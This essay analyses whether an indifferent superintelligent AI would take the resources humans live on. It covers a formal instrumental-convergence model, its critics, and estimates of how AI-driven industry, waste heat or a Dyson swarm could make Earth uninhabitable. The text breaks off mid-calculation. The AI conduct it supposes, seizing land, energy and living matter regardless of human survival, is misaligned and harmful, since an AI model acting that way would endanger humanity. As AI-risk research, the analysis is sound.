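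These bottlenecks can make the conflict smaller or larger. An AI that is short of chips gains nothing by taking a nearby town's electricity to run computers, but one with idle chips and no electricity would gain a great deal. Suppose a chip that uses 0.7 kilowatts rents for two dollars an hour. The energy in a day's food, about 2.4 kilowatt-hours, could run the chip for about 3.4 hours if converted to electricity without loss. That would earn about seven dollars, compared with ten cents for selling the electricity on the grid. Most of the seven dollars pays for the chip, but an owner who already has the chip and lacks the electricity to run it loses the whole amount.

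Present AI systems also depend on human work that machines and electricity cannot yet replace. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can all fail together because they share software and equipment. If the systems cannot restore themselves, they need people to do it, so a shrinking human population weakens them too. Under the paper's assumptions, AI then never drives the human population to zero. This protection weakens as the systems learn to restore themselves. It can also weaken without better technology, because a growing number of AI systems must share a limited supply of human help.

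In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined machines working faster and on an ever smaller scale, eventually turning "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought". At that point nearly everything around us would be raw material. An AI could convert very little of what humans use in an afternoon, but over ten years it could put solar panels on farmland, build chip factories and replace many of the technicians it depends on. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger over decades than over days, and stronger for an AI that can build its own industry than for one that must wait for human suppliers.

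### From a shared budget to a conflict

Energy and matter can be converted to other uses, so an AI can have a use for the resources humans need even if it doesn't share those needs. This makes a conflict of interest possible, but the conflict could be extremely small. A couple with a shared bank account may argue over a case of wine when money is tight and hardly notice the expense when they are rich. Yudkowsky compares an AI that won't leave Earth its sunlight to a billionaire who won't give away $77. A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks a moderately advanced civilization could avoid serious trouble from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

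We also can't infer from convertibility how an AI would get what it wanted. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that a company with a new mining technology can increase both its own supply of metal and everyone else's. But a company that uses up the easily reached deposits leaves others with less, even if it steals nothing. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an acquisitive superintelligence would often stop short of taking everything, partly because it would have an interest in what humans went on producing. That interest would last only as long as human output was worth more to the AI than any other use of the same land and energy.

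## A mathematical model of an AI that is indifferent to humans

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a small mathematical model of an AI that can gather resources from places it doesn't care about, in order to test two hopeful predictions. Frank Tipler had asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone, while J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser had argued that such agents would behave ethically because cooperation and trade benefit them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. The model is useful mainly because it makes the assumptions behind that reasoning explicit.

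Benson-Tilsen and Soares use their model to predict where a superintelligence's plan would lead, not which steps it would take. Some people object that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that you can predict that a chess program far better than you will win, even though you can't predict its next move.

### Regions, resources and lunches

The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each time step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ and the agent chooses an action for it. The region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions, and its options in a region depend on what it commits there. Resources include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. For example, the agent may be unable to affect a distant region until it acquires the means to travel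 there.

The agent's utility is a sum over regions:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Only the final state counts. The agent compares all the strategies that its resources allow and chooses one with the highest total.

Suppose an AI runs computers in a desert and cares only about how many games of chess they play. Some distance away, people live in a valley with a river. The AI is indifferent to the valley, which in the model means that the valley's term in the sum does not depend on the valley's state.

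Let *N*(*R*, *a*, *s*) be the resources that the agent gets back from a region after committing resources *R* there and taking action *a* in state *s*. An action is null if *N*(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊆ *R*, so that the agent gets back at most what it put in. Planting flowers in the valley just to look at them is a null action. If the AI puts a spare turbine in the river, the next day it has both the turbine and some electricity. This action is non-null because it produces a new resource, and it preserves resources because *N*(*R*, *a*, *s*) ⊇ *R*.

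A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region where every action preserves resources and at least one action is non-null. Running the turbine is a cheap lunch. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that requires no resources, as if the AI could collect the electricity without a turbine. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if those plans leave the necessary resources unused. If the AI has only one turbine and needs it on another river, running it in the valley is not compatible with its other plans.

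### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if an optimal strategy is compatible with a cheap lunch in region *i*, and *U*ᵢ is constant, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. Adding the lunch takes nothing away from the other regions, and the AI doesn't care what happens in region *i*, so its total utility stays the same. The AI therefore loses nothing by using the river, but it may do just as well without it.

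Theorem 2 adds the condition that the resources are useful. Let *u* be the highest utility that the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *v* be the utility it gets from them with a plan that uses the proceeds of a cheap lunch in region *i*. The lunch must be compatible with that plan and supply the resources by the time the plan needs them. Then:

If *U*ᵢ is constant and *v* > *u*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

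In the proof, region *i* adds the same number *k* to every strategy's total because *U*ᵢ is constant. A strategy with only null actions in that region gains no new resources from it, so its total is at most *u* + *k*. Taking resources from the region and using them elsewhere gives a higher total, *v* + *k*. Any optimal strategy therefore takes something from region *i*. If the valley's electricity allows even one more game of chess, the AI will take something from the valley.

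Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about region *i*. Let *D* be the difference between the highest and lowest values of *U*ᵢ, which is the most that anything happening there could matter to the agent. Then:

If *v* > *u* + *D*, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

Suppose the best and worst states of the valley differ by 3 points for the AI, and the electricity would add 5 points from chess. By using the river, the AI would gain 5 points and lose at most 3. So some concern for a region doesn't protect it if the AI would gain more elsewhere by taking the region's resources than it could lose in the region. In the terms of premise 5, *v* − *u* is the opportunity cost *c* of taking nothing, and *D* is an upper limit on *w*, the value of human survival under the AI's own goals.

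### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, resembling spent fuel. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

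Suppose the human region starts as 1010 and one other region, with a weight of 1, starts as 0000. The table gives the best outcome for four weights on the human region.

| Weight on the human region | Human region at the end | Other region at the end | Score | Best score if the AI leaves the human region alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.25 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 1X1X | X111 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
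| 2 | 1111 | XXX1 | 9 | 6 |

With a weight of 0, the AI burns all four human bits and uses the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. If it left the human region alone, it would have to burn two bits of the other region to flip the remaining two, for a score of 2. A weight of 0.25 doesn't change its plan. The human region can now change the score by at most 4 × 0.25 = 1 point, while burning it adds 2 points elsewhere, so Theorem 3 applies.

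Theorem 3 applies here only for weights below 0.5. At a weight of 0.75, the AI keeps the two human 1s, which are too valuable to burn, but still burns the two 0s, which add nothing to its score. At a weight of 2, it flips those 0s to 1s and burns three bits of the other region to get the energy. The human region then contributes 8 points and the other region 1. Flipping a bit uses energy and produces none, so it is a null action. The AI changes the human region in this case because it has preferences about that region, not because of Theorem 3.

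The Bit Universe also provides an answer to Tipler. Suppose there are a thousand other regions, all starting as 0000. An indifferent AI that leaves the human region alone scores 2,000, and one that burns it scores 2,002. The human region now adds only a tenth of a percent to the score, but the AI still burns it. The weight needed to stop it from burning everything is still 0.5, because each extra 1 is worth as much as the one before. If extra 1s counted for less and less, a smaller weight would be enough.

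However, Theorem 2 guarantees only one non-null action, so an AI that needs very little may do very little harm. Suppose the only other region starts as 1110. An indifferent AI can raise its score from 3 to 4 by burning a single human bit. It then has no use for the other three human bits and may leave them alone for good. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, likewise distinguishes between taking some of a region's resources and taking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a stronger result for the Bit Universe. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the human region has bits, every optimal strategy of an indifferent AI burns all the human bits or all but one.

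They also write that the agent does not leave the human region alone, whatever its values are, but this depends on a utility function that counts 1s. The general model also allows an AI that gets 5 extra points if the human region ends as exactly 1010. This AI would leave the region alone, because it would score 7 by doing so and at most 4 by changing it. If it got only 1 extra point for 1010, it would burn all four bits. In this model, an AI that values leaving people as they are will do so only if it values this more than what it would gain by changing the region.

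### What the model assumes

*Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post that explains the proofs, says they prove instrumental convergence. A reader objected that a claim about real agents is not a mathematical fact, so one must also ask how much the result changes when the model does, and how closely the model matches reality. The blogger agreed. Tarsney thinks results based on such specific rules about regions and resources can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

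Thorstad objects that the model takes the weight on the human region as given. Designers could make it large, and the AI would then bring resources into that region, as in the last row of the table. He also suggests multiplying the value of each action by γ, the AI's estimate of the probability that humans would judge the action not to be catastrophic. If γ were 0.1 for burning the human region and 1 for leaving it alone, the score for burning it would fall from 4 to 0.4, below the score of 2 for leaving it alone. Both proposals would work in the Bit Universe, but the theorems don't address whether developers can reliably give a real AI such a goal. Thorstad also suggests, among other things, a limit on utility and an aversion to risk. In the model, these would do little to restrain a completely indifferent AI, because every outcome is certain and any gain elsewhere is enough reason to take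 resources from the human region.

The agent also knows the result of every possible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes it more or less omniscient, and that we cannot use the model to predict when an agent with limited knowledge would start to behave this way. They still expect a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximizes utility to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how. This seems reasonable for a very good planner, but we can infer little from it about a system that often misjudges the results of its plans.

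The model allows very little human resistance. People in the valley can break the turbine, because the valley's response to each action can include that. But they can't go to the desert and cut the power to the computers, since each region changes only through what the AI does there. The AI itself isn't part of any region, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its destruction only crudely, with a rule that it loses its actions when certain regions enter certain states. Separating the regions also leaves out some dangers to humans. Smoke and heat from real factories in the desert could reach the valley, but in the model the valley is safe from anything the AI does elsewhere.

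Cheap lunches are also rarer than the name suggests, because every step must return what it used. The turbine meets this condition. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give solar panels as an example, but a solar panel doesn't meet it, because it takes a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. We could count that whole period as a single step, but the AI would then have to do without the energy in the meantime. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that extra options can't make an agent's best option worse if getting them has no downside, but acquiring real resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the model, *New paper* (2015), includes a broader condition, that the resources must be useful enough to be worth extracting.

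In another model, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people value several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and an AI's goal includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the AI's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its goal is at its minimum. Its example is a system that recommends content to users and affects four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. No value can fall below zero, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. A value of 5 for each gives people a total of 20. If the AI counts only revenue and quality, it ends with about 7.1 for each of those and zero for the other two, a total of about 14.1.

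The AI in this second model always has a use for whatever it takes from community well-being, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares's AI might have no use for anything in the human region. How badly people fare in the second model depends on what the minimum is, since people can live with very little diversity in a website's recommendations but not with very little food.

### Trade and the value of the Earth

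Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that agents in their model will trade and cooperate only while this gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. None of the three theorems covers trade, but the conclusion follows from the assumption that the agent maximizes utility. If an agent would gain 3 units by buying electricity from the valley and 4 by seizing the river, it seizes the river. If a fight would use up 2 of those 4 units, it buys the electricity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept Waser's prediction of cooperation for a machine that is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but reject it for one with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Such a machine could rearrange the human region, and humans could not stop it.

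Trade is a non-null action if it brings in new resources. Taxation is too, and Thompson expects it from an AI that gives no weight to human welfare but wants people to keep producing. Theorem 2 would therefore hold whether the AI bought a town's spare electricity, taxed the town or destroyed it. But because only the final state counts, the AI would have less and less reason to protect human production as that state approached.

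The theorems don't establish whether an AI would gain by stripping the Earth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call it implausible that the resources would not be worth taking, and cite estimates of the energy in sunlight and biomass on each square metre of land. This is an empirical judgment about physics and engineering. They also argue, correctly, that richer resources in space would not be enough to protect the Earth, since an AI might collect both. To show that an AI would leave the Earth alone, one would have to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yielded, counting what the machines could have produced elsewhere. If every machine could produce more in the asteroid belt, sending one to Earth would be a loss. But this applies only while machines are scarce, and machines that can build copies of themselves would make the shortage temporary.

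Benson-Tilsen and Soares support their judgment by noting that humans have readily gained a surplus from the Earth's resources. This is good evidence that the Earth yields more than it takes to extract at human levels of technology, but weaker evidence about an AI with access to space, because humans have never had the option of working somewhere with more resources.

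## How humans could lose the energy they live on

An indifferent AI could take some of the Earth's resources without hurting anyone. People would die only if it took enough of the resources that feed them, or made their surroundings too hot, cold or dark. Whether that happens depends largely on quantities, and physics sets fairly firm limits on some of them.

A watt is a unit of the rate at which energy flows. An adult lives on about 100 watts of energy from food. In the table, the figures for plants and for sunlight reaching the Earth come from Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), and the figure for present energy use comes from Balbi and Lingam's *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024).

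| Flow of energy | Watts | Multiple of present energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies of eight billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.04 |
| Human industry, transport and homes | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| Photosynthesis by all plants | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 |
| Sunlight that the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 6,000 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8,500 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 19 trillion |

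Feeding humanity takes far more energy than the 800 gigawatts in the first row, which is what our bodies use. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same figure for what it would take to keep everyone alive. But wheat stores only about a thousandth of the sunlight it gets, so growing 8 × 10¹¹ watts of bread takes 8 × 10¹⁴ watts of sunlight. Real farms use about ten times more, because people eat meat and much of the soil is poor. Including pasture, they cover about 48 million square kilometres and receive nearly 8 × 10¹⁵ watts of sunlight, or 10,000 times what our bodies use. Crops also need rain, which depends on sunlight evaporating water from the sea. Growing everyone's food under lamps, at an efficiency of 2%, would take 4 × 10¹³ watts, twice what civilization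 uses today.

### Land and water for machines

The simplest way for humans to lose their food is for machines to occupy the land that grows it. Present industry is too small to do this worldwide, so the danger comes from industrial expansion, the very fast growth of mines, factories, power plants and computers run by AI systems. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, a physicist estimates that an economy whose machines could build more machines without human labour would double in size roughly every year. He does not think a shortage of raw materials would stop this growth, but energy does limit its speed. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, an essay by the same physicist, explains that a solar-powered economy's growth is limited by how long its panels take to generate the energy used to make them. If a panel takes a year to do that, and all its output goes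 into making new panels, the number of panels doubles every eight months at best.

If solar farms supplied all the energy people use today, at 10 watts per square metre of land, they would cover 2 million square kilometres. If energy use doubled each time the economy did, after four doublings the farms would need 32 million square kilometres, more than the world's roughly 28 million of desert and other barren land. After six they would need nearly all the land outside Antarctica. Better panels would postpone this. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculates that machines could harvest 6 × 10¹⁵ watts from all the world's land, at about 40 watts per square metre, which is enough for two more doublings. Floating panels at sea would allow others. Freitas quotes Drexler, who imagined artificial plants that spread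 by themselves, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". Ordinary solar panels would also displace food crops if they covered this much land.

This would require control of the land but no scientific breakthrough. An AI could seize the land, or it or its owners could buy it if they could outbid farmers. An AI in no hurry would probably use deserts first, because they are sunny and people would defend them less fiercely than farmland. That would give people some warning.

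Fresh water could run short sooner, though only in some places. A one-gigawatt data centre that got rid of all its heat by evaporating water would use about 36,000 tonnes a day, the same as the home use of 240,000 people at 150 litres each. That would be a serious drain on a dry valley, but on a coast the machines can use seawater.

### Living matter as fuel

An AI could also burn what grows on the land. Freitas estimates that each square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, with about 10⁷ joules of usable energy per kilogram, or 10⁸ joules in total. A sunny eight-hour day delivers at most about 10⁷ joules to the same square metre. The living matter thus holds about as much energy as ten days of sunshine, and an AI could burn it only once. A solar farm on the same ground would produce as much energy in four months, all of it as electricity. If an AI cleared a forest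 for energy, it would probably do so mainly to use the sunlight the trees were blocking. The bodies of all living people, at the same energy per kilogram, would power present civilization for about two days.

An AI might also want living matter for its carbon, but if it could mine coal, it would have little need to harvest forests. Living matter is about 23% carbon by weight, compared with only 0.03% for the rocks of the Earth's crust, and Freitas describes it as an ore that supplies both carbon and the energy to process it. But by his figures, coal deposits hold roughly ten times as much carbon as everything alive, and coal is a better fuel.

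Even so, fairly modest burning could do serious damage, and it would take only chainsaws and furnaces. Freitas estimates that nature could not replace the losses if something removed between 0.4% and 10% of all living matter each year. If living matter holds as much energy per kilogram as wood, the lower rate would supply only about 60% of the energy people use today, and the upper rate about 15 times today's use.

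Freitas was mainly concerned with a much faster process, in which microscopic robots eat living things and turn them into more robots. He calls this global ecophagy, and others call it "gray goo". If each robot took 100 seconds to copy itself, and nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of a single robot could consume the whole biosphere in about two hours. But Freitas assumes that making a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules of heat, so robots working at that speed would burn up the living things they feed on. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to take about 20 months. He concludes that people could detect them early and send defensive robots. This is reasonable if the defenders have comparable technology, but in a takeover the AI might be the only side with it. Nobody has built such robots, and Freitas thinks designing them would take a long, deliberate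 effort.

### Waste heat

All the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space. The Earth now radiates about as much as it absorbs from the Sun. If machines add heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates that too. Radiation increases with the fourth power of the temperature, so a little warming gets rid of a lot of heat. Balbi and Lingam's formula for the warming can be written as

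Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + *q*)^(1/4) − 1]

*T*₀ is the temperature before the machines add any heat, measured from absolute zero, and *q* is their waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. If *q* is 1%, the temperature rises by a quarter of one percent. That is about 0.6°C for the layer of air that radiates most of the Earth's heat to space, which is at about 255 kelvin, and 0.7°C if we use the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, as Balbi and Lingam do.

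One percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 60 times present energy use, which would take six doublings to reach. Spread over the whole Earth, it is 2.4 watts per square metre, compared with 0.04 for today's waste heat and the 2.7 that Balbi and Lingam cite for the heating effect of the greenhouse gases people have added. Six doublings would therefore add roughly as much warming as greenhouse gases have so far. This would be very harmful, but it would not wipe out humanity. Freitas estimates that the Earth can safely bear at most about 10¹⁵ watts, and mentions speculation that 2 × 10¹⁵ might melt the polar ice caps. His limit is meant to preserve the present climate, and humans could survive well beyond it.

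The next table uses the formula to convert higher temperatures into energy use. Balbi and Lingam discuss the thresholds at 6, 12 and 42 degrees. Warming of 85 degrees corresponds to the "Kelvin Limit" in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026).

| Warming | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 500 | 9 | If sudden, possible collapse of biodiversity worldwide |
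| 12°C | 1,050 | 10 | Large regions too hot for humans and other mammals |
| 42°C | 4,300 | 12 | The planet may lose much of its water |
| 85°C | 10,700 | 13 to 14 | The average surface temperature reaches 100°C |

The formula leaves out feedbacks, which probably lower the fatal level of energy use. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Above some threshold, this process runs away until the oceans have evaporated. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte et al., 2013) used a three-dimensional climate model and found the threshold at about 375 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over the globe. Earlier models had put it lower. The present value is about 341, according to *Modeling the surface temperature of Earth-like planets* (2015), so 10% more sunlight would be enough. If waste heat has the same effect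 as absorbed sunlight, the runaway would begin at about 600 times present energy use. This is a little over nine doublings, compared with the twelve that the simple formula gives for 42 degrees. Nine or ten doublings is a reasonable estimate of where the Earth becomes uninhabitable, though the exact number is unknown.

Balbi and Lingam find that heat from energy use growing 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would grow about 500-fold in nine years. The oceans would delay the warming only briefly. At 600 times present energy use, the extra heat would at first warm the top 75 metres of the sea by a degree about every 110 days.

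Machines releasing this much heat would use up all the world's coal in less than two years. The AI would need a larger source of energy, such as nuclear fusion, which could run on heavy hydrogen from seawater for millions of years, or power beamed from space.

Solar panels on the ground heat the planet much less, because the sunlight would have arrived anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. But Balbi and Lingam point out that panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so they absorb light that would otherwise have gone back to space. Suppose 100 watts of sunlight falls on pale ground that reflects 30. A black panel absorbs all 100, adding 30 watts of heat. If it generates 20 watts of electricity, that is 1.5 watts of extra heat for every watt of electricity, about half as much as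 a nuclear power station adds. On dark soil the extra heat is close to zero. An economy that runs on solar panels would therefore probably take the farmland before it overheated the planet, whereas one that runs on fusion could make farmland too hot to farm even if it left most of it unbuilt.

Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will cut waste heat elsewhere, for example by planning better routes for cargo ships, before AI's own growth overtakes the savings. The possible savings are tiny, because ending all human energy use would cool the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree, not counting the effect on greenhouse gases.

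The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests that an AI might boil the oceans to cool its computers. Boiling them would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in nearly a thousand years. To do it in a decade, the AI would have to release heat about a hundred times as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun, and people would be dead long before the oceans were gone.

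### Sunlight intercepted in space

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical shell of solar collectors orbiting the Sun that captures most of its light. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out in *Eternity in six hours* how automated machines might build one from the planet Mercury. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface and use a tenth of the energy to throw material into space. Turning half of this material into collectors takes five years. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury so that the machines can lift more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaches the machines as useful energy.

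Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. The first square kilometre of collectors supplies about 3 billion watts, of which 300 million go into lifting material off Mercury. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules to lift, so the machines launch some 33 kilograms a second. Half of the material launched in five years makes about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Six rounds of such growth would be enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the machines would take Mercury apart completely in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

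Critics doubt the schedule. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation that it would take 174 years to recover the energy spent on dismantling the planet. That figure can apply only to a much smaller set of collectors, since a complete swarm would recover the energy in about four hours. The Quantum Milkman also criticizes the plan, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. Heat is a more serious problem than recovering the energy. Only a tenth of the energy would lift material off Mercury. If the rest turned into heat there, mostly within four years, the surface would reach about 13,000 kelvin, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Machines could instead do much of the processing in orbit, and they could use far less material. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures allow for collectors half a millimetre thick,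 but they expect the real ones to be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame. Films that thin would need only about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, not counting the frame. It is therefore still plausible that a swarm could be built in several decades, even if taking the whole planet apart would take much longer.

For most of that time, people on Earth would notice nothing. In the final years, the swarm would double in size every six to nine months. If it surrounded the Sun evenly, the Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight about four years before the swarm was complete and 10% about two years before. Half the light would disappear in the last few months. With just 10% less sunlight, the Earth would eventually cool by about 7°C, roughly the difference between the last ice age and today.

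In complete darkness, photosynthesis would stop at once, and people would have only stored food. At first, the Earth would lose enough heat each day to cool the air by about two degrees, or enough every eleven days to cool the top 75 metres of the sea by one degree. Places far inland could freeze within weeks, while tropical seas might take a year or more. Cooling the whole ocean by one degree would take about a year and a half.

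But the Earth might not freeze. The energy that the collectors absorb would eventually leave them as infrared radiation, unless the AI stored it or sent it elsewhere. If the collectors radiated it evenly outwards, the Earth would receive about as much power as now, but in a form that plants can't use. The Earth reflects 30% of sunlight but would reflect very little infrared, so by Balbi and Lingam's formula it could warm by as much as 27°C, though the air would absorb some of that heat high above the ground. According to the book's website, infrared from the collectors would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. Losing the light is the more certain danger, because without it plants would die whether the Earth warmed or cooled.

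Peters (2025) found in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* that life on Earth could continue alongside a swarm of solar panels around the Sun only if the panels were farther from the Sun than the Earth is. Panels closer in would either overheat or take too much of our sunlight, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A complete shell outside the Earth's orbit would not block our sunlight, but it would trap enough heat to warm the Earth by 140°C.

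An AI might also mine the Sun, lifting out its gas to use as fuel in fusion reactors. In principle, this would yield far more energy than it used, because fusing one kilogram of hydrogen releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms of gas off the Sun's surface. But even if a swarm put the Sun's entire output into lifting, removing all the gas would take tens of millions of years. A swarm big enough to start the work would already have either blocked the Earth's sunlight or let it through.

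The sky could also go dark much sooner, without any work in space. Freitas considers solar-powered robots that float in the air and build copies of themselves from carbon dioxide, water vapour and nitrogen. They could block the sunlight after using only 0.2% of the carbon in the atmosphere. Starting from one robot, this would take about two days, and the sunlight would go from 1% dimmer to completely blocked in the last three and a half hours. These robots are among the most speculative machines in this discussion, and Freitas says building them from so few elements would be very difficult.

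### Which losses could come first

The table ranks the main possibilities by how early they could matter, except for the robots, whose date nobody can estimate.

| What humans lose | When it becomes dangerous | What the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland and fresh water | Locally, almost at once; worldwide, after four to eight doublings of solar-powered industry | Existing technology and control of the land |
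| Forests and crops, as fuel | When burning supplies somewhere between 0.6 and 15 times present energy use | Existing technology, but also a reason not to use better fuels |
| A bearable climate, through waste heat | After nine or ten doublings | Fusion, or power from space, on a vast scale |
| Sunlight, through a Dyson swarm | In the last few years of several decades of construction | Automated mines and factories in space |
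| Living matter or sunlight, through microscopic robots | Between two days and two years after release | Machines that nobody knows how to build |

Losing land is the most credible danger because it would only take more of what people already build. Waste heat involves the best-understood physics, but it would take a source of power that doesn't yet exist at that scale. A swarm is possible under known physics but would require engineering that can run for decades without human help. Its effect on people would depend on where the AI put it.

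### Why heat might drive industry into space

The same limits apply to the AI. Computers need to shed heat, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information rises in proportion to absolute temperature. An AI that kept expanding on Earth would therefore make its own working conditions worse, but it could tolerate much more warming than people can. A planet 42°C warmer would raise that minimum by only about 15%, and real chips use so much more than the minimum that other problems would matter first. Humans would be in mortal danger after energy use had doubled about ten times, while by the simple formula the Earth's surface would reach 100°C only after thirteen or fourteen doublings. If energy use doubled every year, the AI could keep growing for several years after the planet had become unlivable for humans.

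An AI could also get around the heat limit by blocking sunlight, which would be worse for people. Balbi and Lingam mention shades in space as a way to offset waste heat. If an AI blocked all the sunlight, it could release 6,000 times as much energy as people use today without warming the planet, but every plant would die. Freitas rejects giant sunshades partly because of their effect on photosynthesis, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to care about.

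The better argument for safety is that the Earth is a poor place to expand. Industry on Earth can double its energy use about nine times before its waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable, but it would take 44 doublings to use the Sun's whole output. Balbi and Lingam see expansion into space as a way past the heat limit, and Freitas calls it the only way that preserves the present environment in the long run. An AI that planned ahead would want to move into space early, and it wouldn't have to ruin the Earth first. Armstrong and Sandberg's project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels and a small mine, which they think a major government could set up today.

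*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) doubts that moving computers into low orbit would relieve the Earth much, because a vacuum carries heat away only by radiation and because launches use so much energy. Neither problem looks decisive. A radiator at 27°C needs a little over one square kilometre to shed a gigawatt of heat, and the solar panels supplying that gigawatt would need more than three times that area. Zhu and Zhu are right to count the heat from the launch. But if a rocket burns 500 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit, and each kilogram of satellite supplies 50 watts, the satellite needs only about four months to supply as much energy as its launch used. Manufacturing adds to this, but computers on the ground have to be manufactured too.

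An AI would still begin on Earth, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue on their book's website that leaving the planet intact would slow it down. It might expand on Earth and in space at once. If it moved into space instead, humans would face danger from a swarm rather than from heat, and that danger might arrive decades later.

That danger is avoidable, however. Peters describes a partial swarm at about twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22% of a sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine, and turn 4% of the Sun's power into electricity while warming the Earth by less than 3°C. That electricity would be nearly 800 billion times humanity's present energy use. An AI that wanted the rest of the Sun's power as well could leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, which Yudkowsky estimates would mean giving up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could otherwise collect.

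## What it would cost an AI to spare humans, and whether slight concern is enough

Space holds so much energy and matter that a powerful AI might settle elsewhere and leave the Earth alone. Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, points out that humans can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one planet, while AIs could live almost anywhere. He expects them to leave and "never look back", as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. But millions of people still live in that valley, and Kenya gets nearly half its electricity from wells drilled into the hot rock beneath it. Tipler also expects AIs to be peaceful, because science depends on a free exchange of ideas. If he is right, humans would be safe even if resources were scarce, so this point doesn't strengthen the argument from abundance.

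In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues, as he and Benson-Tilsen did with their model, that an indifferent AI "can just harvest both" the Sun and the Earth, however small the Earth's share of the total resources.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Online, many people who want AI development to go faster (they call themselves effective accelerationists) make the same argument as Tipler. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He imagines an AI that has surrounded the Sun with collectors and could leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight. The Earth blocks as much light as a flat disc of the same radius *R*, and at the Earth's distance *d* the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The hole would therefore cost the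 AI this share of its energy:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6.37 × 10⁶ / 2.99 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

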